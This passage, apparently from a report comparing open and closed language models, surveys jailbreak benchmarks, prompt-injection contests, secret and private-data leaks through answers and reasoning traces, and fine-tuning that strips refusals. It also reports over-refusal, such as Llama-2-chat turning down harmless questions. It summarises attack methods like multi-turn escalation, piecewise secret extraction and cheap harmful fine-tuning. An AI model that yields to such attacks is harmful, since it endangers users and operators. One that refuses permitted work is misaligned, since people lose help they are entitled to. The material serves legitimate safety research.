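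Models did worse on requests that came with background information. One gives a voter's age, job and hobbies and asks for a personal email containing a false claim about election fraud. Without any attack, Llama-2-70B-chat complied with 9% of these requests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with 52% and Mixtral with 81%. Such requests may matter more than the standard ones because the answers are harder to find with a search engine. Spending ten minutes on Google per request, one of the researchers found answers to half of 20 requests from AdvBench, an older benchmark, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests with background information.

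### Why the developer mattered more than the size

Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters from six families and found no link between size and robustness within a family, although earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. The exception was copyrighted text, which the largest models reproduced more often, perhaps because smaller ones couldn't recall it. Robustness differed greatly between families, and the researchers concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

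Mazeika and colleagues' own training experiment is stronger evidence, because it allows a comparison between two chat models built from the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B. Other developers built the first, Zephyr 7B, which complied with 83% of the plain standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues built the second with much the same method and data, but also generated attacks throughout training and taught the model to refuse them. It complied with 1% of the same requests. The extra training took 16 hours on eight GPUs. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational quality, compared with 6.5 for Mistral AI's own chat version.

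Training could therefore give a base model from one of the weakest families strong refusals at modest cost, but the protection was uneven. The success rate of attacks that search using the model's weights, the kind it had trained against, was 90.5% on Zephyr and 0% on this model. When a second model reworded the requests, the success rate fell only from 70.0% to 57.5%. No defence stopped every attack across the 33 models tested, and none of the attacks worked well on all of them.

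### How scoring changes the verdict

A published attack success rate depends on how the test is run and scored. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation procedures in earlier papers. Many of these looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. With that scoring, changing how many tokens the model could write moved the success rate by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer has more room for a refusal phrase. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses a classifier that is less sensitive to length.

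An answer can also avoid refusing without being any use to a criminal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They then built a benchmark of 313 prompts with checkable answers, and an automated judge that scores each response as follows:

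$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.25)/2 = 0.5$. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer rated 1 on both.

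To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. They had planned to take answers only from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat, but so few jailbreaks worked that they added a version of Mixtral retrained to comply. On the same scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average compared with the human ratings. The StrongREJECT judge and the HarmBench classifier each overstated it by only about 0.01, so HarmBench's results don't appear to be inflated in the same way.

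Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, a later open-weight model from Meta. Most produced poor answers. The jailbreak that scored highest on GPT-4o got 0.74 on both GPT models and 0.72 on Llama-3.1-70B. An attacker who tried all 37 on each prompt and kept the best answer would have scored 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama-3.1-70B. Neither the closed models nor the open one offered much protection against this approach.

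Many jailbreaks scored poorly partly because they make the model less competent. Souly and colleagues separated willingness from ability in two ways. They tried the jailbreaks on the retrained Mixtral, which would answer without them, and applied them to 171 harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

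The problem with scoring has persisted. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and two other open-weight models, using 50 requests. When they scored answers by searching for refusal phrases, translating the requests into less common languages was the most successful attack, at 96.0%. The same attack was the least successful, at 2.7%, when a judge applied StrongREJECT's criteria. Of the 50 final answers they checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

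Better scoring doesn't always make a model look safer, though. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama-2-7B-chat the same 50 requests in plain English, without any jailbreak, and collected 100 answers to each at a common default setting. In their main test, the model had given no successful answers to these requests. Over 100 attempts, the StrongREJECT-style judge found a harmful answer to half of them. Simple probability explains how this can happen. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is:

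$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If a model fails with probability $p = 0.01$ on each attempt, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of at least one failure. The one-half figure may be too high, because the judge could make a mistake on any of the 100 answers, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the judge against human ratings. Still, a benchmark that collects one answer per request will miss rare failures.

### What strict refusal costs

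A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all these tests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured how often models wrongly refuse, using 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They added 200 similar questions that a model should refuse, and labelled all the answers by hand, using "partial refusal" for an answer that objects to the question but also helps with it.

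| Model | Harmless questions: full refusal | Harmless questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat with its safety prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original safety prompt, Llama-2-chat fully or partly refused nearly 60% of the harmless questions. Even without the prompt, it refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues think the model had learned to react to words such as "kill" without properly accounting for the rest of the sentence. They say Meta dropped the default safety prompt partly because of an early version of these results.

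These figures are much higher than Meta's own false-refusal rate of about 0.05% for ordinary requests. Both can be right, because XSTest uses only harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones, and unsafe questions to compare them with, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical user will be wrongly refused. GPT-4 fully refused the same share of unsafe questions as Llama-2-chat without its system prompt, but less than half as many harmless ones, so a model can be as strict with unsafe questions without refusing so many harmless ones.

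Few models managed that balance in a larger test. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 difficult but harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. The models that refused more of the toxic prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the harmless prompts and Llama-2-70B-chat 96.0%, while Mistral AI's large model refused 9.7%. Cui and colleagues kept prompts that several leading models had rejected, so the high figures don't represent ordinary use. But Claude 2.1 is closed and Llama-2-70B-chat is open, and both were among the strictest, which again suggests that the developer's policy matters more than access to the weights.

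Meta's later models were less cautious, and Llama-3.1-70B refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Shang and Wei (2025) tested four attacks with 500 prompts each and found that all four jailbroke this generation more easily than Llama 2. They suggest that Meta had put more weight on helpfulness. Newer models were not consistently weaker, however, as GPT-4 Turbo was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo against three of the four attacks. Larger models showed no clear advantage.

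### Long conversations with newer open models

Most of these tests use a single message, but people who want a harmful answer can keep talking. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for the networking company Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 separate hostile prompts and also ran automated conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which an attacking model adapted to the answers, for instance by starting with harmless questions and gradually asking for more.

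| Model | Developer | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
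| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Chang and colleagues say that conversations were two to ten times as effective as single messages, though their own figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Some of the increase arises because an attacker who adapts over ten turns has more chances than one who sends a single message. Whatever the cause, a model's refusal of the first message is weak evidence that it will still refuse by the tenth.

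The ranking is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues suggest that models held up better when their companies had put more work into alignment, and Mistral AI's position at the bottom fits its stated policy. But Gemma 3 1B is a very small model, and some attacks may have failed because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted. The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both to run the conversations and to judge whether the attacks had succeeded. The results also include some failures to keep instructions secret, which is a different problem from helping with a crime.

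The study included no closed models, so it can't show that open ones are worse. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the security product that Chang and colleagues used for the tests, and their report recommends buying protection of this kind.

### Open and closed models compared in 2026

Newer benchmarks have tested both closed and open-weight models, and two of them found closed models clearly ahead. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a care robot. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The middle half of the closed models all did better than the median open-weight model, so a few excellent models can't account for the difference. The closed group also included one of the worst performers, GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%.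 That model is much older than most of the others, and age and size may also explain part of the gap between the groups.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) compares models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Direct attacks on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 70.0% of the time, and the model was substantially more vulnerable than every closed model tested, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2. It refused most requests for openly malicious code but often agreed to steal login details or weaken access permissions when the request looked like routine work. The paper describes this as a persistent gap between open and closed models, but a single open model is weak evidence for such a general claim.

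The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, looks far more resistant to jailbreaks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops shared AI tests. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across all the systems tested, but by only 3.3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B. Three other open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the models are safe, because the figures cover only the change in unsafe answers, and a model that already answers many plain requests has less room to get worse. The attacks may also have been poorly suited to these models or made the requests look more suspicious.

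Closed models also differ widely. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found none for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the newest Claude and GPT models at the time, but several for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses that expert-guided searches had found in its predecessor, but it had at least as many weaknesses as its predecessor in every other area. A search that finds no universal jailbreak indicates the minimum a similar attacker would probably have to spend to find one, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

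Comparisons of open and closed models also can't isolate the effect of safety training. Testers reach a closed model through its developer's service, where a filter may stop a request that the model itself would have answered. They usually test downloaded weights without such protections. Some of closed models' lead in 2026 may therefore come from protections outside the model.

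## Public contests and the disclosure of secrets

Benchmarks such as HarmBench score answers to a fixed list of requests, but a determined person changes tactics after each failure. Since 2023, researchers have studied this behaviour through public games and contests in which volunteers attack models for points or prize money. In most of these contests, players try to extract a secret or make a model break its operator's rules, and in few do they seek dangerous information. The results therefore show directly how models respond to persistent attempts, but they are only indirect evidence about safety training.

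### Three kinds of disclosure

A chat model can leak information from three places. The first is the system prompt, the operator's instructions that precede the conversation, which may include a password or confidential business rules. The second is private data that the model can access while it works, such as emails or patient records. The third is text memorised in the model's weights during pretraining.

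Someone who runs an open-weight model at home writes the system prompt and supplies the data, so neither is secret from them. Disclosure of these matters when a business hosts a model for other people, and that risk exists with closed models too. Memorised text is stored in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model receives it.

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily teach it to protect confidential information. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* that many alignment methods concentrate on a limited set of harmful behaviours. A diagnosis is ordinary text that the model should give to one person and withhold from another, whereas instructions for a bomb are objectionable whoever asks for them. An operator's password fits none of the risk categories that Meta used in training Llama-2-chat.

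Sam and colleagues ran 500 scenarios in which the system prompt contained a password, a piece of confidential information, and an instruction to release the information only to a user who gave the password. They then repeated the test with a standard jailbreak wrapped around the request.

| Model | Access | Keeps the secret from a user without the password | Same, with a jailbreak | Releases it to a user with the password | Same, with a jailbreak |
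|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Open | 99.4% | 50.6% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | Open | 94.4% | 15.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 100% | 40.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 99.8% | 97.8% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 100% | 100% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
| o3 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

GPT-4o never revealed the secret in response to the jailbreak, but it also refused most users who had supplied the right password. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak, which would protect a secret without distinguishing users who are allowed to have it from those who aren't. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the table how a large open model would compare with the closed ones.

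### Tensor Trust

An online game had already shown the same trade-off in Llama-2-chat. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) simulated a bank in which each player wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players tried to get in using prompt injection, text that makes a model disregard its operator's instructions. The players produced 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences.

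Toyer and colleagues turned the best of these attacks into two benchmarks, one with 775 attacks meant to make the model grant access without the code and one with 569 meant to make it print the code. The benchmarks also measure how often a model accepts the correct code, to identify models that deny everyone access.

| Model | Resists granting access | Accepts the correct code (first benchmark) | Resists printing the code | Accepts the correct code (second benchmark) |
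|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 49.4% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |

The smallest Llama model resisted more of the first set of attacks than Claude 2.0, mainly because it refused so much. It accepted the correct code less than a fifth of the time, and once responded that it would be unethical to deny someone access over something as personal as a password. The largest Llama model followed legitimate instructions more often but printed the code in more than four-fifths of the second set of attacks. Toyer and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-chat's long, helpful rejections often leaked part of the protected prompt.

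Llama-2-70B-chat had refused every plain standard request in HarmBench, so strong refusals evidently don't make a model good at keeping secrets. The percentages overstate how often an ordinary attack would work, because Toyer and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on at least two of three other models. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, since players wrote their defences for the closely related GPT-3.5 Turbo.

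### The 2024 capture-the-flag contest

The 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, let defenders use filters as well as prompts, whereas Tensor Trust allowed only prompts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers hid a random six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B-chat. They also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and safe, worded much like Llama 2's own safety prompt.

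In the first phase, teams could add up to 512 characters of instructions and two filters. One was a short program that could alter or block the model's output, and the other asked a language model to check or rewrite it. The organisers excluded defences that made the model much worse at ordinary questions. Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44.

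In the second phase, attackers could practise freely against random secrets before they tried to extract a fixed one, with ten guesses for each defence. A successful attack earned:

$$\big(\max(0,\;1050-50c)+b\big)\times 0.85^{\,n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of scored chats the team used on that defence, $b$ is a bonus of up to 200 points for being among the first to succeed, and $n$ is the number of teams that had extracted the secret. A team that extracted the secret first, in three chats, scored $(900+200)\times 0.85^2 \approx 795$ if one other team later succeeded. The rules therefore rewarded teams for preparing an efficient attack and for beating defences that had stopped other teams.

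Attackers held 137,063 chats and extracted a secret in 5,461 of them (4%). Every defence was broken by at least one team, although only 35 of the 65 attacking teams broke any. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail, because an attacker with unlimited practice needs only one method that works.

Longer conversations made up a larger share of the successes. The last column below gives the success rate at each length, estimated from the published shares.

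| Attacker's messages in the chat | Share of successful chats | Share of unsuccessful chats | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8% | 82.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 4 to 7 | 12.6% | 4.1% | 11% |
| More than 7 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 6% |

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that single-message tests are inadequate. The pattern fits that conclusion, but longer conversations may not have caused all of the difference. More skilled teams may have preferred longer chats, and the rate may be lower after seven messages because players kept going that long only against unusually strong defences.

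Debenedetti and colleagues don't report success rates for the two models separately. The closest evidence is one winning team's observation that six of the seven best defences used Llama-2. The team found that it was easier to make Llama-2 reveal the secret than GPT-3.5, but Llama-2 usually revealed it in a form so close to the original that a filter could catch it. Once an attack worked on GPT-3.5, the model could follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama-2's better results therefore seem to come from a combination of good filters and a less capable model. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024) used the same set-up and also found that Llama-2 disclosed information more easily, printing its system prompt on request when GPT-3.5 did not.

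Another winning team tried to use the models' safety training. Its prompt described sharing the secret as harmful, unethical and illegal, in the hope that the model would treat the request like a request for help with a crime. The team also used false secrets and a filter, so the contest can't show how much the moral language contributed. A third team found that threatening the model with fines or ethical consequences didn't help much.

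All three winning defences used false secrets as decoys. These slowed attackers down, but the best teams learned to recognise them. Simple filters were easy to evade because attackers could extract the secret in harmless-looking pieces and reassemble it. Some filters even helped teams confirm a guess without using a scored attempt, because the model responded differently when an answer contained the real secret. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that developers should test a defence against people who know or can guess how it works, and consider how each part affects the whole system.

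A six-character string is unusually easy to filter because defenders know exactly what to look for, which they wouldn't if they were trying to block disinformation or protect a whole customer database. The contest also didn't test safety training by itself. It didn't compare the models with the same models before safety training, and its results combine the effects of the model, the added instructions and the filters.

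### Contests with more models

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), allows a rough comparison between open and closed models. It drew more than 2,800 people, who wrote over 600,000 prompts. In ten challenges, players had to make a model drop its assigned task and either print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine within days, though the organisers had thought the challenge prompts robust. Nobody solved the last, which allowed only emojis as input.

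During practice, 8.5% of prompts succeeded on FlanT5-XXL, an open-weight model from Google, compared with 7.2% on ChatGPT and 7.4% on GPT-3. The small difference is weak evidence about safety training, because the target phrase was harmless and there were no safety grounds for refusing it.

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025, with a prize fund of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models acting as agents, with simulated tools and rules to follow. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the 44 scenarios included leaking medical records, deleting a calendar and selling insulin above the legal price. Gray Swan (2025) published the results for each model, and the table shows some of them.

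| Model | Access | Rank out of 22 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Closed | 1 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 4 | 2.41% |
| Command R | Open | 11 | 3.72% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Closed | 19 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 20 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | Open | 21 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 22 | 6.49% |

The three lowest-ranked models were all open-weight models from Meta and Mistral AI. But Command R, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, did better than some of OpenAI's closed models, so open-weight models aren't always less resistant. Seven of the 22 models remain anonymous, so a full comparison is impossible. Players broke every model many times in every scenario, and neither size nor general ability predicted resistance well.

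The contest also gives some evidence that models are worse at protecting confidential information than at refusing to produce prohibited content. When players attacked through the chat itself, confidentiality breaches had an average success rate of 7.8%, compared with 4.8% for prohibited content. When players hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a file or web page, the rates were 29.8% and 15.9%. These averages can be compared across types of attack, but not with the leaderboard, where the overall rate was about 3.4%.

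A follow-up contest focused on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, but the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was closed.

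Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on all the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Practising on a weakly defended open model may therefore be poor preparation for attacking the best-defended closed models.

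### What volunteers find, and what they can't show

People with something to win look for weaknesses that benchmark designers haven't thought of. HackAPrompt's players came up with a type of attack that was new to the organisers. In Tensor Trust, players could see which attacks had succeeded against their own accounts, so they copied and combined them, and the dominant strategies changed within weeks. A fixed benchmark covers only the attacks known when it was made, but contests can supply better test material. The 2025 contest's organisers collected 4,700 of its strongest attacks, and most models broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

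The success rates are harder to interpret because they depend on what counts as an attempt. In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the prompts that players submitted for scoring. Prizes also affect which models players target. Successful prompts against ChatGPT earned double points and FlanT5-XXL had its own prize, and each model attracted at least four times as many practice prompts as GPT-3, the default choice.

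Players sometimes satisfy the judge without achieving the real goal. One challenge in the 2025 contest was to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and a player passed the automatic check by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. A few experts can also produce many of the most important results. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of attacks that worked on several models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person.

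The players chose to take part, enjoyed the work or wanted the money, and ran no legal risk. Their success rates can't show how many people would try to misuse a model, how skilled those people would be or how soon they would give up. Comparisons between models in the same contest are more reliable, especially when the organisers hide the models' names, as they did in both agent contests. Most models in the 2026 contest also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

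### Private records and visible reasoning

Contests pay people to devise ingenious attacks, but a model may disclose private data when a user simply asks for it. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from six families, without jailbreaks, as assistants for organisations such as hospitals and tax offices. The system prompt contained invented records for three people and an instruction never to give a user anyone else's data.

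Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, disclosed another person's details in 4% of direct requests, but when the user supplied a wrong detail and asked for a correction, it disclosed the true one 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 10% of these cases and Gemma 4 31B in none. But even Gemma 4 31B gave the right answer 96% of the time when asked whether another person was older than the user, which partly reveals a protected birth date. Otroshi Shahreza also compared versions of Apertus from successive post-training stages and found that the later stages didn't consistently make it safer.

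Models that reason before answering can also leak data through their reasoning trace, the intermediate steps they write out, which some services show to the user. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that open-weight models often kept a secret out of the answer but repeated it in the trace. An automated attacker caused a leak in the answer or the trace with 11 of 12 attack ideas against DeepSeek V4 Pro, six of 12 against Kimi K2.6, five of 14 against Nemotron 3 Ultra and none of 12 against Claude Opus 4.8.

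Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from another firm. The study made only a dozen or so attempts per model, which is a very small sample. In its clearest example, the system prompt forbade DeepSeek to disclose the secret "in your final answer", so the model arguably followed the rule as written.

Academic tests support the basic finding with larger samples and stricter rules. Four of the model families in Otroshi Shahreza's study could show their reasoning, and in 3% to 49% of their completed replies, protected data appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, turning reasoning on cut the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the answer, the trace or both. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) similarly found that models told to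 replace private details with placeholders still used at least one real detail in their reasoning 19% to 78% of the time.

Most leaks may still be visible in the answer. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined 4,000 pairs of traces and answers from four models. Sensitive information appeared in both the trace and the answer in 2,855 pairs, only in the trace in 440, and only in the answer in 402. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed the leak in 11% of all pairs.

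These results don't show that open models reveal more sensitive data in their reasoning traces than closed ones do. Otroshi Shahreza tested no closed models, and *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* left GPT-5.4 out of this comparison because no trace was available. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also hide the trace from its users, though it may keep the data in its logs.

### Memorised training text

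Closed models can also release text that they memorised in training. Ahmed (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four of them. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel in nearly word-for-word blocks, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did need a jailbreak. Claude then reproduced some books almost in full, scoring 95.8% in one case. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts, eventually refused to continue, and scored 4.0%. Refusals can therefore limit this kind of disclosure, but a low score doesn't show that the text is absent from the weights.

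There is less evidence on open-weight models with safety training. Ahmed notes that earlier work extracted substantial amounts of copyrighted text from open-weight models, but that finding doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. A refusal like GPT-4.1's would probably give less protection in a downloaded model, because the user could keep retrying unobserved.

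## Experiments that retrain or edit the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can change its weights until it stops refusing, instead of searching for a prompt that works. To find out how hard it is to remove the refusals this way, researchers retrain or edit a released model and compare how often it refuses, and its general ability, before and after.

### Removing refusals for under $200

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tried to undo Meta's safety training in all three sizes of Llama-2-chat by training the models further on a single GPU. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The 2024 revision also covers Mixtral-Instruct.

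They wrote their own test of 783 harmful requests because AdvBench, the older benchmark, was repetitive and had little on large-scale risks such as biological weapons. The new requests covered hate, harassment, crime, killing, misinformation, hacking and weapons.

| Llama-2-70B-chat | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of 783 harmful requests | 744 (95.0%) | 5 (0.6%) |
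| General knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Refusals fell by 99.3%. The original model accepted 39 requests and the retrained model accepted 778, about 20 times as many. Scores on the two ability tests rose by a negligible 0.01, which indicates that the retraining did no general damage. The retrained model also refused only about 12 of 103 requests for copyrighted text, although the retraining data did not cover that subject.

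The same method greatly reduced Mixtral-Instruct's refusals, while its MMLU score fell from 0.683 to 0.676. This result is weaker evidence about safety training, because Mistral AI had reported doing hardly any.

Lermen and colleagues mostly counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, though a person also read every answer from the retrained 70-billion-parameter model. They didn't score how useful the harmful answers were. Their figures therefore show that the model became willing to help. The help was probably competent, since the model's ability scores held steady, but those scores don't prove it. To prevent misuse, the team withheld the retrained weights, the data and the exact method, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Later teams have reached similar results with other methods.

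### Losing safety by accident

A company that adapts a chat model for its own product may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of harmless instructions. They went through each dataset once and followed the official guidelines for Llama. They then gave the models 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got a 5.

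| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models still avoided the most harmful kind of answer to most requests, so training on harmless data weakened their safeguards much less than deliberate retraining did. But a company that trains a model for a tutoring app on ordinary data has no obvious reason to test how it handles malware requests afterwards. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got more harmful answers than requests in other categories, perhaps because the original safety data covered them less well.

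Lyu and colleagues raise a fair objection to part of this experiment. They repeated the Alpaca training on Llama-2-7B-chat and found that it didn't make the model any better at following instructions, so a developer would have had little reason to use the retrained model. They instead studied fine-tuning on school mathematics, which has a measurable benefit, and examined the role of the prompt template. This is the fixed text that an operator wraps around each user's message, and it may include a safety prompt. The attack success rates below are for their 400 plain harmful requests.

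| Safety prompt during fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Maths accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 6.5% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt both during training and afterwards gave the worst result. Leaving it out of the training and adding it afterwards preserved nearly all the refusals and most of the gain in maths. Lyu and colleagues started from the idea that a model may learn to comply with any request in the format it was trained on, so that changing the format makes it cautious again, but they say they understand the mechanism poorly. The method also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cut the attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.5% and lowered maths accuracy by less than one percentage point.

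Adding examples of refusals to the training data also helped, bringing the success rate on plain requests close to zero. It worked less well on 100 harmful requests written to look like maths problems. When the safety prompt was present during both training and use, 12% of these still succeeded, compared with 4% when it was present only during use. Neither remedy stops an operator who wants the harmful answers.

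### Fine-tuning a closed model

Qi, Zeng and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They uploaded training data, and OpenAI trained the model and gave them access to the altered version, but not to its weights.

Deliberate tampering also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its rate of very harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the same examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3% to 50.0%. With 100 examples, the rates reached 91.8% and 80.0%, so the closed model complied more often than the open one. OpenAI's data screening did not block any of the harmful training data. The researchers told the company before they published, and it may have improved its defences since.

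Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried three measures that the provider of a closed model can take but the publisher of open weights can't enforce.

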